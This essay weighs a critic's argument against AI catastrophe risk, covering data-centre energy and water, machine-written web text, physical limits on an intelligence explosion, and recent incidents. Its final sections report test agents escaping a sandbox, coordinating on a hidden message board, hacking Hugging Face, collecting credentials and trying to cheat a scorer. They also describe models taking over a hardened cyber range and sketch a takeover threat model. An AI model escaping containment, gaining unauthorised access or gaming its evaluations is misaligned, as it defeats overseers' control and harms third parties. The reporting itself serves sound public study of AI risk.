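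The companies' other main reply is that they buy clean power. The IEA reports that technology firms signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, and that data-centre companies' contracts now equal almost half of the electricity the sector uses. In 2024 the grids that supplied Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, but Google counts only 94 grams after subtracting its clean-power purchases. The electricity for a median prompt therefore causes about 0.02 grams of emissions by Google's accounting, and about 0.08 grams by the grid average.

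Which figure is fairer depends mostly on whether Google paid for wind and solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built. Where it did, the company deserves the credit. But solar farms generate no power at night, when the grid may well burn gas to keep a data centre running.

### Local effects

Osborne's environmental case is strongest in the places where data centres cluster, and world averages hide this local demand. The IEA finds that data centres account for as much as 20–30% of electricity demand in some of these places. Ritchie puts their share at more than 20% in Ireland and about a quarter in Virginia. In Alberta, Canada, developers asked to connect 16 gigawatts of data centres, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 gigawatts.

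Demand on this scale does not always raise household bills. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a large, steady customer on a grid with spare capacity can lower prices by spreading that cost more widely, as the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, compared American states and several other places between 2019 and 2024 and found that rising demand did not necessarily go with rising prices.

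Data centres can raise electricity bills when generating capacity is short, even for people who have never used a chatbot. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states, including Virginia, pays power stations in advance to be available, and customers cover the cost through their bills. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for the year from June 2025 to data centres, including some not yet built.

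Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by burning gas on site. The best-known case is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI opened a very large AI data centre in 2024. The site is a former appliance factory near several mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry and poor air. The local grid could not supply enough power in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaigning legal group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. xAI had no air permit for them; local officials had treated them as temporary equipment that did not need one.

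In July 2025, after protests and a threat of legal action, the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The city's tests had found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone, the main component of smog. Residents were exposed to a known kind of pollution for about a year before a regulator set limits on it, and nobody can say with confidence how much it harmed them. This is stronger evidence for Osborne's claim that the damage is happening now than for his claim that it is measurable.

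The situation in Memphis may become more common. Developers in the United States plan 47 gigawatts of gas power at data centres, according to Kauf, although the IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The IEA tracked 21 of the largest AI sites in the United States and found that 19 were within 65 kilometres of a city with at least 100,000 inhabitants.

Water follows a similar pattern. Google's median prompt uses 0.26 millilitres on site, about five drops, which is trivial unless a great many prompts draw on the same small river or reservoir. In February 2026, Eco-Business reports, residents protested over data centres' water use in Johor, a Malaysian state that has become one of the world's largest data-centre hubs. Google says it will use air cooling at new sites where water is scarce, which should help, though it uses somewhat more electricity.

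Local opponents blocked or delayed 20 of these projects in the United States, worth an estimated $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025 alone. Planning boards and utility regulators can address much of this harm, and some have begun to.

### How much of the web machines now write

Text has become almost free to produce, so cost no longer limits how much of it people publish. Kauf estimates that the electricity that data centres use today could generate more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

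Estimates of how much machine-written text is published online depend heavily on what counts as machine-written. A chatbot may write a whole article, draft one that a person then rewrites, or correct the grammar of something a person wrote. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, examined 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found that 74% contained some AI-generated text but only 2.5% were entirely machine-written. Graphite, a search-marketing agency, counted an article only if a detector attributed most of it to AI. In its sample of 65,000 English-language articles, the share that met this test rose quickly after ChatGPT appeared and levelled off at about half from mid-2024.

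Detectors work by looking for statistical traces. Many early ones relied on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N words it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(each word, given the words before it))

Machine-written text tends to score low on measures of how unpredictable its words are, because models usually pick likely words. Plain or formulaic human writing scores low too. Liang and colleagues showed in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. Newer detectors are trained on large collections of human and machine text, and the best are much more accurate. Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, found in 2025 that the leading commercial detector made almost no errors on longer passages.

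An estimate for the whole web can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable when judging one student, because it is possible to correct for them. If a detector wrongly flags a share F of human articles and misses a share M of machine-written ones, then:

true share = (flagged share − F) / (1 − F − M)

Graphite tested its detector on articles from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all written by people, and it flagged 4.2% of them as machine-written. It missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The detector flagged half of all articles, and correcting for these errors lowers the share only to 48%. The errors would matter more if the detector did worse on text that people had edited or that newer models had written. If it missed 20% of such articles, the true share would be about 60%.

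The sample is probably a bigger problem than the detector. Graphite used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and many newspapers block its crawler, which makes the web look more machine-written than it is. Graphite's result supports saying that about half of new articles in a large public archive are machine-written, but not that half the internet is.

### Whether anyone reads it

Much of this text seems to have few readers. Graphite also looked at the articles that appear in Google's search results, and its detector attributed only 14% of them to AI, or about 10% after the same correction for errors. If machine-written articles make up half of what people publish but a tenth of what a search engine shows, most of them probably do little to pollute the information people read.

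This is good evidence against the most alarming accounts, but it covers only articles that are mainly machine-written. Ahrefs found some AI text on 86.5% of top-ranking pages in 2025, and almost no relationship between how much AI text a page had and its position. Google doesn't seem to penalise AI text as such, and a page drafted with a chatbot and then checked by a person may be good. None of these figures measures whether search results have become less accurate or less useful.

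The accuracy of chatbots' own answers is easier to test. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a study of about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants had given to questions about the news. Journalists from 18 countries checked the answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often missing or misleading sources. The assistants have improved since then, so the figure is probably lower now, but people were relying on those answers at the time.

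Most of the evidence on trust is about what people say. The Reuters Institute at Oxford University found in a 2025 survey of six countries that 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, against 62% for news made entirely by humans. This shows that people dislike the idea, but not that machine-written text has made them trust what they read any less. It would be hard to use a survey to separate its effect from the many other reasons people distrust the news.

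The clearest measurable damage is to publishers' traffic. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, against 15% when it did not. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of question that trigger a summary. A publisher that loses visitors also loses advertising income, and can measure the loss. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over its summaries in September 2025.

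## Whether physics rules out an intelligence explosion

Osborne calls the idea of an intelligence explosion "a religious eschatology dressed up in scientific language" (eschatology is religious thought about the end of the world). He also argues that the energy computers need and the laws of thermodynamics rule it out. Business Insider quotes him as writing that these obstacles are "consequences of physics", which no clever engineer could get round. The article includes no specific law or figure. The best-known physical limit on computing is the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information at a given temperature, but Osborne may have meant something else.

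### Good's argument

I. J. Good published the original argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in EncycloSearch). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good concluded that such a machine would set off a chain of self-improvement and leave human intelligence far behind.

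Good's argument doesn't establish how much better each machine would be, or how long it would take to design. Suppose AI systems take a year to double the efficiency of AI software, and each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The total time in years is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which never exceeds five. In theory, the software becomes infinitely efficient after five years. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the last, ten doublings take about 33 years and twenty take about 340. Good's premises hold in both cases, but only the first is an intelligence explosion.

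In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains the term in a critique of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity by 2045. Kurzweil bases this date on what he calls an exponential trend in technology. But an exponential curve doubles at regular intervals and never reaches infinity, so his trend doesn't produce a mathematical singularity. PBS's *Are Singularities Real?* adds that the infinities in physicists' equations generally come from idealised assumptions, and that nothing in nature corresponds to them.

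Osborne is therefore right that no real process can follow the formula to the end. In the example, though, a physical limit makes little difference. If it stopped the software improving after twenty doublings, the software would already be a million times as efficient, only three weeks before the date when the formula reaches infinity.

### The objection as a series of steps

Osborne's physical objection probably runs something like this:

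1. Every computation takes energy and hardware.
2. Energy and hardware are finite.
3. Greater intelligence takes more computation.
4. So the intelligence of AI systems cannot grow without end.
5. The growth will stop before AI becomes far more intelligent than people.

Hardly anyone disputes the fourth step. In Sequoia Capital's *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist Dan Roberts points out that AI systems are physical objects and that any superintelligence would be subject to the physical limits of computation. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that takes the intelligence explosion seriously, say that progress must eventually plateau.

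The fifth step, which would make the fear of superintelligence baseless, doesn't follow from the others without an estimate of where the ceiling is.

### Calculating the Landauer limit

Ordinary computers constantly lose information. An AND gate, one of the basic components of a chip, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so information about which it was is lost. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that most processors discard information this way at every clock tick, up to one bit per gate.

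The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this loss has an unavoidable cost in heat. Erasing a bit forces something that could have been in either of two states into a single one, which lowers its entropy, roughly its disorder, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. At temperature T they do so by absorbing heat of at least kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this is:

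(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit

One joule is therefore enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Applying this to AI requires an estimate of how many bits a computer erases in one FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. In the Forethought paper *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume ten. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it loses 8, and they allow a little more for intermediate steps.

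3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

Today's AI chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The physical limit is about 3 million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). At that limit, the arithmetic that a 130-kilowatt rack of AI chips does today would need about 0.04 watts, roughly what a small indicator light uses.

Ten erasures per FLOP is a rough figure, but even if the true number were a hundred, the limit would still be several hundred thousand times the efficiency of present chips. If the energy efficiency of AI hardware kept improving by 40% a year, its recent rate, chips would take about 44 years to reach the limit.

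Conventional chips will reach their limit much sooner. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that chips of the present kind can become about 200 times more efficient, which would take 16 years at the same rate. Further gains would require a different technology, which may not arrive. But the 200-fold limit comes from a manufacturing method, so it is the kind of engineering problem that Osborne says he isn't talking about.

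### What the limit leaves out

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible gate loses none, because its inputs can be reconstructed from its outputs. One example takes two bits and returns the first unchanged and a second bit that records whether the two differed. A computer made of such gates could in principle use less energy per operation than the Landauer limit allows an ordinary one, but it would have to store many intermediate results and run slowly to limit other energy losses. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* reports that ideas from reversible computing already save some energy, but a practical reversible computer for AI is still a distant prospect.

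Better algorithms matter more than more efficient chips. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit, but it doesn't determine how many operations a problem requires. A program that solves the same problem with a thousandth of the arithmetic saves as much energy as a chip that uses a thousandth of the energy per operation, and developers need no new physics to write it.

Davidson and colleagues combine these possibilities in a measure called effective compute, in which halving the computation a task needs counts the same as doubling the hardware. Their estimates of the room for improvement are very large:

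| Source of improvement | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 10¹³ times |
| More efficient chips, up to the Landauer limit | about 10⁶ times |
| More chips, using solar energy captured on Earth | about 10⁵ times |
| Still more chips, using the Sun's entire output | a further 10⁹ times |

The software figure is by far the shakiest. They start from a guess that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and assume that OpenAI would train GPT-6, which did not yet exist, with 10²⁹. If the two computations are equally useful, matching the efficiency of human learning would improve software by five orders of magnitude. They then add between 4 and 12 more, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't find the best design for a brain. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, and they take the middle. They call the paper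 a rough research note. A sceptic could reasonably throw out the larger half of the estimate.

Even without any software gains, the chip figures leave far more room for improvement than Osborne's argument allows. His warning about thermodynamics is much weaker than it sounds because it requires the physical limit to be close, and the only such limit anyone can calculate with confidence is millions of times above current practice.

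The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has tried to find a closer one. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, a blog post of November 2025, he compares the promise of superintelligence to a car that needs no fuel. He draws on Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and seems to create a useful temperature difference without using energy. One answer is that intelligence does require energy, because the demon must record what it sees and eventually erase the record, which releases heat.

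Lawrence hopes to turn this into a general principle, but he says his work is far from finished and probably contains errors. The analogy with perpetual motion also has a problem that more mathematics may not fix. A perpetual motion machine is impossible because it has no source of energy, whereas an AI system that redesigns itself draws power from the grid. In a footnote, Lawrence limits the comparison to a "superintelligence singularity", and it is a good argument against the possibility of endless growth.

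### Endless growth and superhuman ability

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level intelligence at that power. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, use the same figure to criticise the AI industry, whose systems they say consume about a hundred million times as much power. This is a fair criticism of current designs, but it also means that those designs use far more power than physics requires.

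A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. If engineers ever matched the brain's efficiency, one such site could run 50 million human-level systems around the clock, and each could copy whatever any other had learned. Together they could outperform any human institution at intellectual work, even if none of them were cleverer than a person.

The brain isn't close to the Landauer limit either. Davidson and colleagues assume that a lifetime's learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 5 × 10¹³ per joule, which is roughly five times as efficient as today's chips and about 600,000 times below the limit. The amount of computation the brain does is very hard to estimate, but even if this figure were a hundred times too low, the brain would still be several thousand times below the limit.

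None of this proves that anything much more intelligent than a person can exist. A participant in the online discussion *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* points out that intelligence might go a thousand times higher, or level off at an IQ of 210. Another replies that an AI a million times smarter than a person would be as alarming as one a billion times smarter, and that human intelligence is unlikely to be the maximum because evolution also selected for other traits. It seems unlikely to me too, but this argument from biology doesn't show how far above us the maximum lies.

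Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that human intelligence has already reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman's gut could not supply enough energy for two larger brains. He thinks digital computers are close to the same kind of limit. But even if he is right about pregnancy, that limit comes from the human digestive system, and a data centre can draw thousands of times more power than a body.

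AI has passed the best humans in parts of at least one field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts how an AI system took 88 hours in autumn 2026 to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The same systems are still worse than people at a great deal of ordinary work. Patel remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. These systems fall well short of superintelligence, which would have to exceed people at nearly everything, but their mathematical results are hard to reconcile with a physical barrier at the human level.

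### Costs that arrive long before the limit

Osborne's argument would be stronger if he claimed that an intelligence explosion is too expensive or too slow, rather than impossible. Dettmers makes the best-known argument of this kind. He begins with the resources needed to move data, which calculations based on the Landauer limit ignore.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists the energy that modern chips typically use. One operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching one 16-bit number takes 80, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic. A chip has to use each number about 500 times after fetching it before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetch. Chatbot companies get partway to that level of reuse by handling many users' requests at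 once. Adding faster arithmetic to a chip doesn't help if the memory can't keep up, and Dettmers says memory already occupies almost all of the chip's area.

He also thinks that graphics processors, the chips that train AI, stopped improving much in performance for their price around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as cutting the precision of each number from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. Progress in most fields needs exponentially growing resources, and until recently better chips supplied them cheaply. Without better chips, spending has to grow exponentially, and in December 2025 he predicted that scaling would last one or two more years.

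Coveney and Succi put numbers on the diminishing returns. They use measurements that OpenAI published in 2020, in which a language model's error at predicting text falls as a small power of the computation C spent on training:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Halving the error therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation, so the distance to the Landauer limit leaves much less room for progress than it first appears to. With no other improvements and the same energy, chips three million times as efficient would cut the error by only slightly more than half. This calculation is the best starting point for a defense of Osborne's physics because it links a physical limit to a measure of what AI systems can do.

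The weak point is the measure of error, which can fall only slightly while a model's ability rises a lot. Coveney and Succi themselves call it a slippery concept that may not track the quality of a model's answers. Their paper also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have driven much of the progress since. They wrote in July 2025 that raising language models to the standards of scientific inquiry was "intractable by any reasonable measure". Within about 15 months, developers had found methods that the formula doesn't describe, and AI had solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

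Dan Fu, who leads work on chip software at the cloud company Together AI, disputes Dettmers' view of hardware. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and chips that answer users often use less than 10%. The company sells computing services, so it has an interest in optimism. Even if its training figure is right, using the chips fully would give at most a fivefold gain, which would only delay reaching the limit Dettmers describes.

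Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, give a broader reply in *But won't we run out of data*, a supplement to their 2025 book. They argue that people learn from far less data than AI systems do and run on far less power, so better methods must be possible, and a shortage will delay developers only until they find them. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over eleven years, that is a gain of roughly 90,000 times, whereas a 40% annual improvement in hardware efficiency gives a gain of about 40 times. They accept that AI could still hit some kind of wall.

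Developers made impressive progress in software while their budgets and stock of chips were growing very fast, so that progress is weak evidence about what would happen if AI systems had to improve themselves on existing chips. New power stations and chip factories take years to build, so an explosion within months would have to come almost entirely from software.

Experiments could hold that back. AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips would have a thousandth of the computing power each. If a share p of research time is thinking and AI makes the thinking s times faster, research as a whole speeds up by:

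1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, even instantaneous thinking only doubles the pace. If they spend a tenth of it waiting, faster thinking can give at most a tenfold gain. Better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, so the share of time spent waiting could fall, but nobody knows how far. The Forethought paper sets such obstacles aside and says that progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits. It is a strong answer to Osborne's argument from physics, but it doesn't address the objection that experiments take time.

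### What forecasters expect

AI already speeds up AI research. Patel reports that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier. It attributed this probably mostly to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic says that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 worth a day.

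METR's finding is the most useful of these, because spending on agents measures effort rather than results. One would expect the pace to double early in an intelligence explosion, but also if AI had removed half of the work and left the slow experiments in place.

Patel said in November 2026 that he expected superintelligence by 2030, though earlier that year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics in which AI has done best, because researchers can measure whether a change improves a model without a deep theory of why. One critic replied that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty, because AI systems learn to score well on a test without acquiring the ability the test is meant to detect. Patel answers that some tests are hard to cheat, such as those that measure how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar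 video game.

Two researchers discussed the question with Patel (2026) later that month in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of a software-driven explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of the explosion above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. They disagree mainly about how far AI systems could improve AI with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence for a long run of such improvements is too thin.

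Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, holds a view closer to Kokotajlo's. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Erdil started out more sceptical but has moved in the same direction. In an April 2025 interview listed in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), he and a colleague expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, in 2045 or later.

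These opinions come from one podcaster's guests, so they can't substitute for a survey of experts, and the precision of the estimates is no reason to trust them more. But if thermodynamics ruled out the kind of intelligence explosion they are discussing, its probability would be zero. Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, puts the probability at up to one in five, and his reasons have nothing to do with thermodynamics.

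### The comparison with religion

Like Osborne, writers on religion have noticed that AI doom talk resembles religious apocalypticism. Russell Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, argues that AI doomsayers, like religious prophets of destruction, also promise salvation. He sees AI doomsaying as faith in technology disguised as fear. Ruby Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council, *The AI Apocalypse*, describes how an apocalyptic story moves through crisis and redemption to utopia, which might be a heavenly kingdom on earth or, in a secular version, a society in which technology has ended scarcity.

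Kurzweil fits this pattern very well. He gives a date, claims the outcome is inevitable, and promises a life without poverty or disease. Some of the industry's language fits it too. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* quotes Elon Musk on a "digital god" and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on "a magic intelligence in the sky". Yudkowsky at first believed the singularity would be good. He declared in 1998 that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity, according to Arc, and in 2000 he founded an institute to help bring it about. He now wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, thinks people who predict destruction and people who predict salvation "serve the same interests".

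These parallels help to explain why the idea attracts people, and they are a good reason to check its arguments with extra care, but they can't show that it is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what is now called the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some of his colleagues distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis. The theory was right even though it did resemble Genesis. Warnings about climate change also involve a coming disaster, a demand that people change their ways and the hope of a better world, and temperature records support them.

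The long record of failed predictions is a better argument than the resemblance. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) points out that people expected nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation to destroy civilisation, and that none has. It adds that readers should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately from the trend. The record justifies starting from a low probability, but it is weaker evidence about extinction than about famine, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Some predictions also fail because people act on the warning. In the Bible, Jonah tells Nineveh that it will fall in forty days, the people repent, and God spares the city.

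Osborne told Business Insider that apocalyptic stories persist partly because they are difficult to falsify. This is a fair complaint about a prediction with no date, or one whose date keeps getting later. In the 1950s the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues studied a small group that expected a great flood on 21 December 1954, and found that some members became keener to win converts after it failed to arrive. Recent AI forecasts have mostly moved to earlier dates as the systems improved. That could reflect evidence or shared excitement, but some of the forecasts are specific enough to be proved wrong, such as Kokotajlo's forecast of superintelligence in 2027.

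## Whether catastrophic risk is still only hypothetical

According to Business Insider, Osborne wrote that "the apocalypse isn't coming" and contrasted that imagined catastrophe with harms people can already measure. In January 2026, the people he criticised relied mostly on theory and laboratory demonstrations. They now have better evidence, although it shows nothing close to an apocalypse.

### The Hugging Face incident

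In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to do this.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. In each task, an agent must find a flaw in a program and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. The company applied fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products because it wanted to know what its models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution.

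Agents that were stuck on these tasks started looking for answers elsewhere. They left one another messages in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software, and used it to reach the internet. Over several days they divided up the work, found Hugging Face login details exposed online, took control of servers there, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

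The agents did all this to try to cheat on a test. Most of them already had the right answers, but some had read online that the test also checks how an agent found its answers, and told the others. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

Some agents took no part in the hacking, which they called unethical in their reasoning. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on a real company's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

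OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop it. One team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. In early July the security team rebuilt the shared service after an outage and incidentally wiped the message board, but testing resumed and the agents had a new board by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an internal alert led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the breach, and that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls can make such attacks over 100 times less likely.

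Those reassuring figures come from the company responsible, and outsiders have been able to check only part of its account. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work on its premises for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. In a blog post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task, and they spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it. This supports OpenAI's explanation of what the agents were after. But the company had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how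 its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own computers.

It wasn't an isolated case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from a test, faked their results or did something else that their users didn't want. We can't tell from this list how common such behaviour is, because nobody has counted the agent runs in which nothing went wrong.

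### The UK's hardest cyber test

The Hugging Face attack was an accident, so it is a poor measure of what AI can do against a well-defended target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since reported a controlled test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. A model first beat an earlier AISI range, which simulated a small and weakly defended company, in April 2026. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in.

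AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped to review the design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the range as the network of a fictional research company, split into corporate, management and research sections. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but without login details for it. Its only objective was to gain administrative control of the research section, and it had no human help.

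Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its success wasn't luck. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a one in twenty chance of doing that, so Astra's true rate is probably higher. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

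Besides running known attacks, the models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The network had automated protection, but nobody monitored it or responded to alarms, and a competent security team might well have noticed an intruder in 15 hours. The network was also small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services.

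The most awkward caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing computers. The result is good evidence that these models can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. However, AISI points out that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could each have improved the models' performance.

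The fact that the safeguards were switched off is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Anyone who can download a model can try to remove its safeguards.

The models' abilities still have limits. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, asked GPT-6 Astra to find new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category.

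### From hacking to the end of humanity

In Zero Energy the models showed a dangerous ability while doing what the testers had asked, whereas the agents at Hugging Face did something nobody had asked for. Together the two cases refute the claims that AI can't do serious hacking and that it only does what it is told. Neither case shows an intention to harm people or an ability to end humanity.

To threaten humanity, a system would need to spend a long time pursuing an aim that conflicted with human survival or control. The agents in July were working towards a test score. Worryingly, however, OpenAI found that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect login details and access that might be useful to the group. Safety researchers had long predicted such behaviour, because access and resources help with almost any goal.

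The system would also have to keep running after its developer discovered what it was doing, which would require computers the developer didn't control. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company began shutting down the test runs once it understood what was happening, then quarantined the model most responsible.

Then the system would need power in the physical world. Controlling a company's servers falls far short of controlling weapons, pathogens or a country's food supply. Finally, people everywhere would have to fail to recover. The system wouldn't have to kill everyone, but it would have to defeat every later attempt to remove it.

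Suppose that each of these four steps has some probability, given that the earlier ones have happened. The overall probability is then the four multiplied together. To reach 10%, they have to average about 56%:

0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 0.10

If each of the four steps is given a probability of 20%, the product is 0.16%, or one in 625. The events of 2026 justify raising the first two figures somewhat, but they provide very little evidence about the last two. The calculation also shows why people who have seen the same evidence disagree so much. Those who expect superintelligence will put all four figures high, because a system much better than people at planning and persuasion would presumably find every step easier, while those who don't have little reason to put any of them high.

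### Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He said that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two days later Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported that the post had more than 150 million views.

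Two current Anthropic employees backed him, and MacInnes quotes both in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

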